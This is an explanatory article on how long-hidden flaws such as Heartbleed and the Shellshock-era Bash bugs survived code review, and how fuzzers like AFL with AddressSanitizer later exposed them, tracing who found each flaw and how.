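# Long-hidden security flaws in reviewed code and the automated fuzzing that exposed them

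## What code review and fuzzing are, and how a flaw stays hidden

Code review and fuzzing are two ways of finding mistakes in software. In a code review, people read the source code, the text that programmers write. In fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer repeatedly runs the software on automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. In a familiar account, experts read some of the world's most important code for years and missed severe security flaws that automated search later found. The usual examples are Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014; the flaws in the Bash command shell that followed Shellshock later that year; and the Stagefright flaws in Android's media code in 2015.

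That account makes several claims, and each could be false independently of the others. Few experts may have read the flawed code. A person may have found the flaw first, or told the fuzzer where to look. The flaws that fuzzers caught are also a poor guide to the ones they missed. Testing each claim requires defining some terms and understanding how a mistake can go unnoticed in running code.

### Errors without symptoms

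A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make the software do something its owner did not intend. A publicly known vulnerability usually has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue; Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160. A latent flaw is one present in released code but not yet publicly known. Its lifetime runs from the change that introduced it to its discovery or fix.

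Many serious latent flaws are memory errors in programs written in C or C++. A program in these languages allocates a block of memory, called a buffer, and gets the address where it begins. To read item *i*, the program goes *i* places past that address and reads whatever is there. These languages leave it to the programmer to check that *i* is within the buffer, and the programmer may forget. Java, Python and Rust check automatically and stop with an error if *i* is out of range.

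Writing past the end of a block of memory is a buffer overflow, and reading past the end is a buffer over-read. The *Secure by Design Alert* that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the FBI includes both in its definition of "buffer overflow". These errors can corrupt data, leak secrets or let an attacker run their own code.

Such an error often doesn't crash the program. The processor stops a program only when it touches memory that the operating system has not given it, and the byte just past the end of a buffer usually belongs to the same program. An over-read therefore usually returns whatever data is stored there and the program keeps running, so an attacker can collect the data without the owner noticing. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, notes that over-writes often lead to crashes while over-reads typically do not.

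Over-writes can be silent too. *Improving Security with Fuzzing and Sanitizers*, by the journalist and hacker Hanno Böck, describes one in the password manager KeePassXC, which bundled a security tool called zxcvbn-c. The tool put a 48-character string into a 48-byte array, leaving no room for the zero byte that C adds to the end of every string. The overflow happened every time the program started, and nobody had noticed. Böck also found an over-read and an overflow in the file-sharing software Samba, both of which occurred during the project's own tests.

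Whether an error shows can depend on the machine. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, traced a crash in a Prolog interpreter to a pointer (a stored memory address) that wrongly held zero. On a Sun 4, the interpreter stopped as soon as it used the pointer. On a VAX, reading address zero was legal, so the interpreter read some machine instructions as data and crashed later in a different place.

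### What a reviewer has to see

Code review happens at two points. Before a project accepts a change, another programmer reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. Later, people may review code that is already in use, which is called an audit. The reviewer of a change has only a few lines to read, but those lines may depend on code in files the change doesn't touch. An auditor has all the code available but too much of it to read.

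Some audits also combine reading with automated tools. When the security firm X41 (2023) audited libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes JPEG images, its staff read the code, concentrating on the functions that other programs call. They also ran an automated code analyser and several fuzzers. The fuzzing found three issues, including an out-of-bounds read. Counting such an audit as "human review" therefore requires checking which method found each issue.

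Some memory errors are visible on a single line, at least in principle. Böck's *Fix all the bugs* has an example from gnome-session, a component of the Linux desktop. The program needed room for a list of `argc` entries plus three more. A comment above the line explained the three extra entries correctly, and the line asked for this much memory:

`argc + 3 * sizeof (*argv)`

Multiplication is done before addition, so the program multiplied only the 3 by the size of an entry. With one argument, on a machine where an entry takes 8 bytes, the list needed 32 bytes, but the program reserved only 25. A reader who trusts the comment will probably overlook the missing brackets.

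A missing check is harder to see because there is no wrong line to find. For each correct-looking copy or read, the reviewer has to ask where each value came from, how large an outsider could make it, how long the buffer is, and whether earlier code has already compared that size with the buffer's length. The answers can be several files away, and they can be misleading. Miller and his co-authors first blamed a crash in an assembler on misuse of `ungetc`, a standard library routine, but the program had its own replacement with the same name and less error checking. The two look alike on the page, so the difference is easy to forget.

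Another of their crashes came from two pieces of code that each looked reasonable. When a user asked the C shell to repeat a command it could not find, the shell put the user's text into an error message and passed the message to a printing function that treats a percent sign as a formatting instruction. The five characters `!o%8f` crashed the VAX version. Whoever wrote the error routine had assumed it would receive only safe strings, and someone reading that routine alone would have had little reason to doubt this.

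Wheeler proposes a checklist under which nobody accepts a change until the review shows that the code validates every untrusted data field. One person had reviewed the Heartbleed change without such a rule, and that was not enough to catch the flaw. The rule takes little effort to apply to new changes, but Wheeler concedes that it does not help much with a large body of existing code.

Ordinary testing has a similar gap. Most developers write tests to confirm that correct input gives correct output, since that is what users complain about, but attackers send incorrect input. Measuring coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests have run, does not help either, because a coverage tool can find untested lines but not a missing check.

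### From line noise to AFL

Fuzzing began on a stormy night, when one of the three researchers behind the UNIX study was working from home over a telephone line and the rain put stray characters into what he typed. He and his colleagues expected the noise, but were surprised that it crashed basic system programs. In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller set the problem as a project for his graduate operating systems class at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

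The resulting program, `fuzz`, produced streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and scripts fed them to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. A program failed only if it crashed or hung; the group did not check whether its output was right. Failure rates ranged from 12 of 49 programs on IBM's AIX, which had been through commercial testing, to 25 of 75 on Hewlett-Packard machines. The programs that failed included the text editors vi and emacs, and one of the most common causes was a loop that filled an array without checking for its end.

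When Miller's group repeated the exercise in 1995, in *Fuzz Revisited*, the systems they could compare had become noticeably more reliable, but failure rates were still significant. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) applies an updated version of the original tools to utilities written by AI agents.

This original form is called blind fuzzing. The fuzzer generates random inputs or randomly damages a valid file, and it does not use the results of one run to improve the next. Blind fuzzing is easy to set up but shallow, because most programs reject invalid input within their first few instructions and the code after that check never runs.

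Template-based fuzzing reaches deeper into a program. Someone describes the structure of a file format or network protocol, and the fuzzer generates inputs that are mostly correct but wrong in selected places. Böck rates this as more effective but a lot of work, which someone has to repeat for every format. The template also limits what the fuzzer tries. For example, Sulley, a fuzzing framework that Wheeler discusses, calculates a message's length fields automatically and by default never sends a message whose stated length is wrong.

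Coverage-guided fuzzing needs no template. The fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches something new, and makes further inputs from it. American fuzzy lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in November 2013 while at Google, made this approach popular. Its main successor, AFL++, branched off in 2017 and works on the same principle. Before AFL, Tavis Ormandy, for example, had used coverage to pick the most useful files from a huge collection and then fuzzed them in the ordinary way. According to AFL's documentation, this worked very well for people who had such a collection.

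### The loop, with a small parser

A parser is the part of a program that takes in raw data and works out its structure. Zalewski used a small one, the JPEG-reading utility djpeg, for the demonstration in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). Before the fuzzing loop starts, a special compiler adds a few instructions at every branch point in the program, so that each run leaves a record of the route it took through the code.

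1. The user supplies a seed, an example input to start from. Seeds are normally valid files. Zalewski gave AFL a text file containing the word "hello", which djpeg rejects because a JPEG has to begin with the byte values FF and D8 (in hexadecimal).
2. AFL mutates the seed. It flips bits, adds and subtracts small numbers, overwrites bytes with fixed values, and later on cuts and splices at random.
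3. It runs djpeg on each mutated file and records the branches taken, along with any crash or hang.
4. It compares the record with those of all earlier runs. When a mutation happened to set the first byte to FF, djpeg still rejected the file, but only after going on to examine the second byte, which meant a branch that no earlier input had taken.
5. It adds that file to the queue of inputs and discards files that led nowhere new.
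6. It takes the next file from the queue and repeats. Starting from a file that already began with FF, AFL soon hit on D8 for the second byte, and djpeg now complained that the image had ended too early.

A blind fuzzer would have to get both bytes right in the same attempt, a one in 65,536 chance if it picks them at random, and then get everything after them right as well. AFL found them one at a time and, after about six hours on an eight-core machine, had built a complete blank grey image, 3 pixels wide and 784 tall, without being given any description of the JPEG format.

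AFL++'s *Technical Details* explains how AFL decides whether a run is new. AFL records steps from one stretch of code to the next, so a run through A, B, C, D, E differs from one through A, B, D, C, E even though both visit the same places. It also keeps a rough count of repeats, so running a step twice instead of once counts as new, but going round a loop 48 times instead of 47 does not. The same document compares these rules on GNU patch, a utility that applies lists of edits, known as diffs, to files. The seed, a dummy text file, exercised 163 branches by itself.

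| What the fuzzer kept | Branches reached | Best input it built |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind, one round) | 205 | First 2 bytes of a diff |
| Nothing (blind, about as many runs as the guided tests) | 265 | First 4 bytes of a diff |
| Inputs that ran a new stretch of code | 1,130 | An almost valid diff |
| Inputs that took a new branch | 2,070 | A diff with one chunk |
| Inputs with a new branch or a new repeat count (AFL) | 2,597 | A diff with four chunks |

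These are the developer's own figures for one program, but a tenfold gap between blind fuzzing and AFL is hard to attribute to chance. The gap shrinks with a better seed. In a second test, which started from a valid diff and had the random mutations switched off, blind fuzzing reached 1,409 branches and AFL reached 2,040. AFL found the only crash in that test.

AFL's loop depends on partial progress changing which branch the program takes. If a program compares a whole password in a single step, a guess with most of the letters right takes the same branch as a completely wrong one, so AFL doesn't keep the better guess. Zalewski gave this as the reason AFL would have trouble turning "hello" into a PNG image and would need a better seed.

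### What people choose

A fuzzer can run unattended for days or weeks, but people set it up, and their choices limit what it can find. The four most important choices are the harness, the seeds, the oracle and the sanitizer.

The harness, or fuzz target, is the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. Böck shows one for c-ares, a library that looks up internet addresses. It converts the fuzzer's bytes to a text string and calls one library function with that string as the name to look up. The other settings in the call, such as the record type and the identification number, are constants. The fuzzer can therefore try any name but only one record type, and it tests only the library code that this function reaches. Somebody has to decide which code needs a harness and which of its inputs to vary.

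People also supply the seeds. *Fuzz testing*, a guide for developers of Google's Fuchsia operating system, makes the fuzzer's author responsible for both the target function and any starting collection of inputs. A good collection can get a fuzzer past conditions that it could not otherwise get through, according to *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026), a literature review. The mutations also rely on human guesses. AFL++ writes "interesting" values into files, such as −1, 255 and 65,535, which its developers thought likely to cause trouble, according to *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026).

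The oracle is the means of deciding whether a run has failed. In ordinary testing, someone has to work out the right answer for every input, which is impractical for millions of random ones. Fuzzing avoids this by using a much cruder check, usually whether the program crashed. Even a crude check can need human judgment. In the 2026 study of AI-written utilities, the researchers examined reported hangs by hand, since a program that seems stuck may only be waiting for more input.

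Checking only for crashes also misses many flaws. A cryptographic library that multiplies two numbers wrongly, for example, does not crash. To catch such errors, Böck recommends giving the same calculation to two independent implementations and treating any disagreement as a failure. This method has exposed faulty arithmetic in OpenSSL and several other libraries. In principle, an oracle can test for any violation that shows up while a program runs, as the survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) notes, but somebody has to think of the violation first.

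### Making a silent error crash

A sanitizer is a compiler feature that stops a program at an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. The most important one for memory errors is AddressSanitizer, or ASan, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues built at Google and described in *AddressSanitizer* (2012).

For every eight bytes of the program's memory, ASan keeps one "shadow" byte elsewhere. A shadow value of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the first, and a negative value means it may use none of them. ASan also replaces the standard routine that allocates memory with one that leaves a forbidden strip, called a redzone, on each side of every block. The compiler inserts a check before the program's reads and writes. The check finds the shadow byte by dividing the address by eight and adding a fixed offset. If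 the access goes beyond the permitted bytes, ASan prints a report and stops the program.

The shadow byte for a five-byte buffer holds 5. If the program tries to read one byte at position 5, which is the sixth byte because counting starts from zero, ASan adds the position and the size of the read to get 6. Because 6 is more than 5, ASan halts the program. Without ASan, the same read would return a stray byte and the program would continue. The fuzzer needs no change because it already detects crashes, and ASan makes an over-read cause one.

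Serebryany and colleagues found that ASan slowed programs by an average of 73% and raised memory use to about 3.4 times the usual amount, which is tolerable in testing but usually not in daily service. Ten months of testing the Chromium browser with ASan revealed more than 300 previously unknown bugs. Fuzzing found many of them, and others came from running Chromium's existing tests, which had missed those bugs when run without ASan. Böck compiled a whole Linux system with ASan, which exposed bugs in Bash, the GNOME and KDE desktops, mail servers and many other programs.

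Like the fuzzer, ASan works only where someone has switched it on. This is true even on OSS-Fuzz, the service Google began in 2016 to fuzz important open-source projects continuously. OSS-Fuzz's *Glossary* describes a build as a project's fuzz targets combined with a fuzzing engine and, optionally, a sanitizer. ASan also misses some errors when it is on. If a program has a block of 100 bytes and writes at position 500, the write can skip the redzone and land inside another valid block, where ASan won't detect it. And if a program requests one large block and divides it into smaller buffers itself, ASan tracks only the large block, so it doesn't report an over-read from one buffer into the next.

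## Heartbleed, found by both a reader and a fuzzer

Heartbleed was a buffer over-read in OpenSSL, the library that many web servers use to encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of the popular websites that used TLS. The first person known to have found Heartbleed was reading the source code, so it fits poorly with the usual account that fuzzers found what experts missed, even though it is the best-known example given for that account.

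### A message that states its own length

The flaw was in a minor TLS feature called the heartbeat, which lets a computer check that the other end of an open connection is still there. The computer sends a few bytes, and the other end sends the same bytes back. The standard for this is Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*. A heartbeat message starts with one byte for its type (1 for a request, 2 for a reply) and two bytes for the payload length, followed by the payload and at least 16 bytes of padding.

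The message travels inside a TLS record, and OpenSSL knows how long that record is. It therefore had two numbers to go by: the amount of data that had really arrived, and the amount that the sender said was in the payload. The code that Henson, in *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats*, added to OpenSSL relied on the sender's number. With the lines in between left out, it did this:

```
n2s(p, payload);
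pl = p;
buffer = OPENSSL_malloc(1 + 2 + payload + padding);
memcpy(bp, pl, payload);
```

The first line reads the sender's two-byte number into `payload`, and the second records where the payload begins. The third reserves memory for the reply. The last copies `payload` bytes from the request into the reply, even if the request contained fewer.

Suppose a client sends the word "ping". A normal request is 1 + 2 + 4 + 16 = 23 bytes long, with 4 in the length field, and the server returns "ping". An attacker sends the same 23 bytes but writes 20,000 in the length field. OpenSSL reserves 20,019 bytes and copies 20,000 of them, starting from the "p" of "ping". The first 4 are the word and the next 16 are the padding. The other 19,980 are whatever followed the message in the server's memory, and the server sends them all to the attacker. The two-byte length field can hold a number up to 65,535,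 so one request can collect up to 64 kilobytes, and the attacker can repeat it as often as they like.

The missing check is one comparison. Henson (2014), in *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, supplied it:

`if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length)`

OpenSSL now discards a heartbeat message without replying if its stated length would make it longer than the record that carried it. In the example, the message would have to be 20,019 bytes long, but the record is only 23. A comment beside the new line cites section 4 of the heartbeat standard, which already contained this rule.

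Two details of the original code make the omission look stranger. Between reading the sender's claimed length and using it, the function passes the true record length, `rrec.length`, to an optional callback, so the correct value appears in the code a few lines above the copy. And the companion function that sends heartbeats does check that its own message isn't too long, although its payload is always 18 bytes.

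Leaked memory was often worthless, but it could contain passwords or the server's private key, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. The internet company Cloudflare doubted that the key was easy to get, so it set up a vulnerable server as a public challenge. The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) reports that two people soon extracted it. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes. *Heartbleed* (Sovanto, 2014), a set of slides from Finland's national cyber security centre, describes one method of finding them, a script that took numbers from the leaked memory and tested whether any of them divided that product exactly. The attack required no login and left no trace on the server.

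### Who had read the code

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student and co-author of the heartbeat standard, wrote the code. Stephen Henson, OpenSSL's most active developer, reviewed it and added it to the project at 22:59:57 UTC on 31 December 2011. The patch had already gone through several rewrites in the preceding weeks, though Portside's *How Heartbleed Broke the Internet*, a repost of a *Wired* article, makes the review sound hasty by saying Henson received the code at about eleven that night and finished before midnight. In a statement to The Register, Seggelmann called the error "a really simple mistake" and added that his reviewer had not noticed the missing check either.

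The author, Seggelmann, and the reviewer, Henson, both returned to this part of the code two weeks before release and missed the serious bug again. They were fixing the reply's random padding, because the original code wrote those 16 bytes over the incoming message instead of into the reply. Only a comment separates that line from the faulty copy before it. Henson (2012), in *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support*, accepted Seggelmann's correction on 27 February 2012, and later versions of the line write to the reply. OpenSSL 1.0.1 came out on 14 March 2012 with heartbeats included.

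Accounts differ on how many other people read those lines in the next two years. The Register thought that perhaps only Seggelmann and Henson had studied them before other companies adopted the code. Schneier wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that no one took the time to review the code after its release. Steve Marquess, who raised money for OpenSSL, wrote in an April 2014 essay, reproduced by Zeus News, that the code had been visible to everyone and that large companies and government agencies relied on it. He added that security researchers, any of whom would have been proud to find this bug, had gone over OpenSSL "with a fine tooth comb", as their papers and advisories showed.

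The papers show that experts studied OpenSSL, but not that anyone looked at the heartbeat functions, a tiny part of a library of 429,699 lines. Reviewers also had little reason to look at them, since hardly anybody used the feature. In June 2015 Böck asked on OpenSSL's mailing list whether heartbeats had any real use, having asked several times before without getting a reasonable answer. Dettman (2015), in *Patch fixing some heartbeat issues (vs latest git master)*, replied for the cryptography library Bouncy Castle that none of its users had ever requested them.

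People who read code and notice nothing usually leave no record, so nobody can work out what share of readers missed Heartbleed. The only known readers are the code's author, his reviewer, and the man who eventually found the flaw. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky (2014) thought the flaw was plainly visible, and wrote that it should not have taken "absolute heroism" and three years for somebody to notice a problem in a patch with an obvious length field.

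OpenSSL could not have done much more code review. The project received about $2,000 a year in donations. Its developers earned most of their money from contracts for particular features, and Marquess complained that, with very few exceptions, these contracts did not pay for code review or maintenance. He told *Wired* that OpenSSL had never had a security audit. MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking* counts 11 developers, most of them giving spare time, while *Wired* describes a core team of four. Both report one full-time developer, but Walden says there were none. The sources probably differ on what counts as a full-time job, since Henson had no regular employer and lived on contract work while devoting himself to OpenSSL.

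Walden found other signs of neglect. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were open when Heartbleed became public. The project's June 2014 roadmap listed a lack of code review among its problems, and OpenSSL did not require a core team member to approve every change until July 2014. Marquess told CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that the saying that enough eyes will find any bug is valid but depends on there being enough of them. He added that visible code does not help if nobody has the time or inclination to look.

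The results of later searching support him. By December 2014 new funding had paid for four full-time developers, and the team had grown to fifteen. From 2014 to 2016 the project disclosed 91 vulnerabilities, about 30 a year compared with 4 a year before. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the rest were already in OpenSSL by then. This is good evidence that the earlier count was low for lack of searching. It is little help in judging whether reading or fuzzing is better at finding flaws, because Walden could identify the method for only sixteen OpenSSL vulnerabilities, all of them found by fuzzing.

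### A line-by-line audit and an oversized reply

Neel Mehta, a Google security researcher, found Heartbleed on about 21 March 2014. He first explained publicly how he found it that autumn, in an interview on Gray and Boileau's podcast, *Risky Business #339*. ForAllSecure's *The Fuzzing Files* quotes him as saying he had been doing "laborious auditing" of OpenSSL, going through its TLS code line by line. He reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April, and Henson's fix credits him with finding it.

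The same ForAllSecure article, published by a company that sells fuzzing software, states that both teams that discovered the bug were fuzzing OpenSSL and noticed unusually long replies. Mehta's words a few paragraphs later contradict this. The article is an example of how the usual account spreads, because its claim is half true.

Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, sold a protocol fuzzer called Defensics. Its engineers programmed in how each protocol was supposed to work, and the fuzzer generated test messages from that description, an approach known as generation-based or "smart" fuzzing. In early April, Antti Karjalainen and Riku Hietamäki were working on a new feature called Safeguard, which checked whether the server's replies met certain expectations, as well as watching for crashes. The checks didn't fully predict the correct reply, but they were enough to detect a badly wrong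 one.

According to Business Insider's *How A Group Of Engineers Uncovered The Biggest Bug The Internet Has*, Karjalainen had just added support for heartbeats when one reply was "unusually large". He and Hietamäki wrote another test to confirm their suspicion, and the server returned as much of its memory as they asked for. The next day their colleague Marko Laakso found that Codenomicon's own server was leaking its private keys. Wheeler dates the discovery to 2 April, while Sovanto, who handled the case for the Finnish authorities, dates it to 3 April.

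Codenomicon's method needed neither the source code nor a sanitizer, because Safeguard served as an oracle that could recognise a leak from the outside. People still had to describe the heartbeat protocol and decide which replies were acceptable. Codenomicon's find was a success for fuzzing, but it depended on somebody choosing to add an obscure feature to a test suite.

Nobody reported the flaw for two years, and then two finders reported it within two weeks of each other. If each had found it on a random day between its release in March 2012 and its announcement in April 2014, the chance of the finds being 13 days apart or less would have been about 3%. That is low enough to justify looking for a common cause, but people tell this story partly because of the coincidence, and the many flaws with a single finder don't get the same attention.

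In February 2014 Apple fixed "goto fail", an error that made its TLS code accept certain invalid certificates, and in March a comparable flaw came to light in GnuTLS, another TLS library. Mehta told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that he began looking because the discovery of such flaws seemed to be speeding up and he became curious about the state of other TLS libraries. Sovanto cites the same two bugs to explain why the finds coincided, arguing that recent events draw researchers towards similar targets. This explanation is less certain for Codenomicon, because Karjalainen's account mentions only the new feature and the new protocol support, which a company in that business would have got round to sooner or later. Schneier calls the timing "an odd coincidence".

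Sovanto treats the Finnish discovery as independent, and neither side's account suggests otherwise, although a leak from one team to the other would also explain the timing. OpenSSL's developers already suspected a leak when the Finnish report reached them on the evening of 7 April. They decided that waiting had become too risky and published that night. It is less clear whether an attacker knew about the flaw earlier. Wheeler cites traffic recordings from four large networks that contain no Heartbleed attacks from before the announcement, which rules out widespread scanning but not a few targeted attacks.

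### Why the usual tools missed it

Many companies tested products that contained OpenSSL, and several sold tools for finding this class of error. Ordinary fuzzers had trouble detecting Heartbleed because, as is common with over-reads, the server kept running instead of crashing, even as it sent its memory to the client. Most of the extra protections developers used against memory errors did not help because they were designed to detect or block bad writes. Some people blamed encryption, which turns a fuzzer's altered messages into nonsense unless the fuzzer has the keys. Wheeler replies that encryption was no barrier here because an attacker could trigger Heartbleed without keys.

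Conventional tests failed for a different reason. In August 2012, five months after the flawed release, Olya (2012) submitted heartbeat code for GnuTLS in *Heratbeat support implemented during GSoC* and mentioned testing it against OpenSSL for compatibility. Such a test connects two programs that both follow the standard, so each states the correct length and returns the correct payload, and the test passes. A test that sent a request with a false length and checked that OpenSSL discarded it would have exposed Heartbleed at once. OpenSSL got such a test only after the bug was discovered, when Bland contributed *Unit/regression test for TLS heartbeats*.

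A coverage report would have been misleading, because a single valid heartbeat request runs the faulty copy and nearly all the code around it, and the report would have marked those lines as tested. Wheeler makes a similar point about mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests then fail. The tool can't alter a missing length check.

Static analysers examine source code without running it, and can follow data from the network to the place where the program uses it. Barton Miller, who ran the first fuzzing study, and James Kupsch looked into whether such tools could detect Heartbleed soon after it was announced, and knew of none that had been able to find it by then. Wheeler (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, collects statements from the tools' makers, who mostly agreed. When customers asked Coverity whether its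 product detected the flaw, the company answered "Not Yet". Paul Anderson of GrammaTech downloaded OpenSSL as soon as he heard the news and ran his company's CodeSonar on it, but it did not find the flaw. Klocwork's analyser needed special settings to find it.

The analysers missed the bug mainly because OpenSSL was so complex. Data passed through so many layers of indirection that they lost track of it. Vendors of commercial tools accept such losses because an analyser that followed every possibility would take too long or report too many false alarms. GrammaTech's product could in principle trace data from the network, but the company left that analysis switched off because it was too slow. When its engineers turned it on for the right section of code, it found the bug. Wheeler doesn't count this as a detection, because someone who already knows which section to check doesn't need the tool.

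As a shortcut, Coverity soon made its analyser treat any number whose bytes a program swaps as untrusted outside input. Programs do this because numbers from a network usually arrive in the opposite byte order from the one most processors use. The shortcut works for Heartbleed, where `n2s` assembles the payload length from network bytes. Wheeler calls the idea clever but thinks it will catch only Heartbleed and a few very similar bugs.

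Wheeler found one apparent exception, CQual++, a free research tool that traces data through a whole program. In messages starting on 18 April 2014, someone at a government laboratory, who did not want to be named, told its developer that CQual++ had found Heartbleed while the proprietary tools had not. This evidence is thin because the report is anonymous and came after Heartbleed was announced, when the person knew what to look for. The same person called CQual++ "a bit difficult to run and interpret", which may be why nobody had used it on OpenSSL in time.

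An analyser helps only if someone acts on its results. Coverity had been scanning OpenSSL since 2006, but Walden found no mention of it in the project's change log between January 2009 and May 2014, a period that covers the whole life of Heartbleed. Coverity would have missed the flaw, but the gap suggests that developers might not have read a warning even if Coverity had produced one.

### The argument over the memory allocator

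One explanation for why testing missed Heartbleed turned out to be wrong. OpenSSL kept some used buffers on its own list for reuse instead of returning the memory to the system. Theo de Raadt, who leads the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, accused OpenSSL in a widely quoted message of having "exploit mitigation countermeasures", by which he meant that its private allocator disabled defences that might have stopped the attack.

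In the 22 April 2014 version of their paper, Kupsch and Miller reported that OpenSSL took large blocks of memory from the system and divided them up itself, which would have hidden the over-read from ASan. Wheeler accepted this at first and wrote that fuzzers would probably not have found Heartbleed in unmodified OpenSSL, even with tools like ASan.

Wheeler and another researcher, Chris Rohlf, each rechecked the source code and found that the division does not happen. OpenSSL reuses whole buffers and gets every new one from the system's ordinary allocator, where ASan can put a redzone after it. On 21 May, in *On Dave and Gunnar show*, Wheeler (2014) announced a correction, saying that traditional fuzzing could not have found the flaw but some variants could have, even with OpenSSL's code unchanged. Kupsch and Miller revised their paper too. The private list did weaken some other checks, such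 as those that catch a program using memory it has already freed.

Experts had first misread the allocator code, but experiments confirmed their second, more careful reading. In July 2014 Christopher Celi of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent a known attack message to OpenSSL 1.0.1e, first under Valgrind, an older and much slower memory checker, and then with ASan. Both tools detected the error, and ASan stopped the program and reported a read of 65,535 bytes. In Wheeler's view, the allocator was too complicated, since specialists had such trouble working out what it did.

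### Finding it again

Celi had started from a message that he knew would work. It remained unclear whether a fuzzer could have produced one unaided until Böck (2015) tried it and published the result in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, on the first anniversary of the announcement. He tried to use no knowledge of heartbeats and to build only what someone unaware of the bug might have built.

AFL could only give a program input through files, but OpenSSL's TLS code expects a network connection. Böck therefore wrote a small harness in which two copies of OpenSSL, one as client and one as server, pass messages to each other in memory. The harness saves every message of the opening exchange, the handshake, to a file, and it can replace any message with a file the user supplies. He compiled OpenSSL 1.0.1f, the last vulnerable version, with AFL's instrumentation and ASan. He used the client's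 first message as the seed and fuzzed only that message.

After about six hours, AFL reported a crash. ASan's trace showed the heartbeat function trying to copy 32,768 bytes and reading past the end of a 17,736-byte block. Böck had at first switched off OpenSSL's private memory list because of the reports about it, but he got the same crash with the default settings. He had also altered the random number generator to make every run behave identically, but this didn't noticeably change how long the crash took to appear.

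The message formats suggest how AFL could turn an ordinary greeting into an attack. Each TLS record has a type byte, 22 for handshake messages and 24 for heartbeats, so adding 2 to it makes OpenSSL treat the greeting as a heartbeat. The greeting's own first byte is 1, which is also the code for a heartbeat request, and OpenSSL reads the next two bytes as the payload length. AFL keeps the changed file because it runs code that no earlier file had reached, and further mutations can then increase the length.

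The length also has to be large enough for the read to run past the end of that 17,736-byte block, because ASan guards only the end. The incoming message sat near the start, so a heartbeat that overstated its payload by a few hundred bytes would have leaked old data from the same block without triggering an alarm. This was not much of an obstacle for Heartbleed, since roughly 73% of the possible values in the length field reach beyond the block, but it might have been with a larger block.

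Kostya Serebryany, one of ASan's creators, told Böck that he had also found Heartbleed with libFuzzer, his own coverage-guided fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, and that it was even faster.

Zalewski (2015), who wrote AFL, responded the day Böck published. In *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, he wrote that he was happy but ought to be as sceptical about his own tool as about other people's. He thought that anyone trying to "discover" a bug they already know about will almost inevitably tune the experiment towards it without meaning to. He proposed asking whether someone would have thought of running the tool in this way, on this code, before the bug was known, and if so, why nobody had done it.

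Wheeler replied that the objection was fair but that Böck's setup was unlike Coverity's byte-swapping rule. He argued that wrapping a network protocol so that a file fuzzer can reach it is a general method that others had used before and that can find many kinds of bug. He said nobody had done this with OpenSSL because fuzzers had a reputation for being shallow and couldn't detect over-reads without help, and because tutorials on combining AFL with ASan were lacking.

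Böck had already conceded part of Zalewski's point. AFL existed when Heartbleed became public, but few people had heard of it, and it needed extra work to support 64-bit programs. He had tried an early version himself but could not get it to work with ASan. He concluded that AFL "probably wasn't in a state" to find Heartbleed easily at the time. AFL also came too late to catch the flaw before release, since released versions of OpenSSL had already contained it for twenty months when AFL appeared in late 2013.

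Although Böck was careful, his experiment still benefited from hindsight. He knew that the bug was an over-read, so ASan was an obvious choice, and he knew that the version he was testing contained a bug, so it was easier to let a fuzzer run for six hours. His result is good evidence that the tools of 2015 could find Heartbleed with little effort. Codenomicon's discovery is better evidence of what fuzzing could do in early 2014, since nobody there knew that the flaw existed.

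Böck also ran the same harness on the latest OpenSSL code, where he had no known bug to look for. It had found nothing by the time he wrote about it, and he suggested trying other protocol versions, extensions and variations of the handshake.

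## The Bash flaws that a fuzzer found after Shellshock

The Bash flaws of September 2014 are better evidence for fuzzing than Heartbleed is, because Michal Zalewski's fuzzer AFL found two serious flaws that nobody had reported. Stéphane Chazelas found the original flaw, which people usually mean by "Shellshock", by thinking about how an old feature probably worked. Without his discovery, Zalewski would have had little reason to fuzz Bash.

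### Program code in environment variables

Bash is a shell, a program that runs commands from a user or a script. On Unix-like systems, every program also receives environment variables, which are named pieces of text handed over by whatever program started it. Most hold plain settings, but Bash also used them to carry code. A user can define a function, a named group of commands, and export it so that other copies of Bash started from the same session can use it. To do this, Bash wrote the function's source code into a variable:

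`greet=() { echo hello; }`

Each new copy of Bash checked all its environment variables when it started. If a value began with the four characters `() {`, Bash replaced the equals sign with a space, which turned the line above into an ordinary function definition. It then passed the result to the parser it used for scripts. The parser should have stopped after defining the function, but it continued past the closing bracket, and Bash immediately ran any further commands in the variable.

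This became dangerous because strangers can often choose what a variable contains. Some web servers produce pages by running a separate program under a convention called the Common Gateway Interface (CGI). The server copies parts of the visitor's request into environment variables. A cookie, for example, goes into `HTTP_COOKIE`. If the program is a Bash script or starts Bash, Bash parses text that the visitor wrote. An attacker could therefore run commands on the server by sending a single web request.

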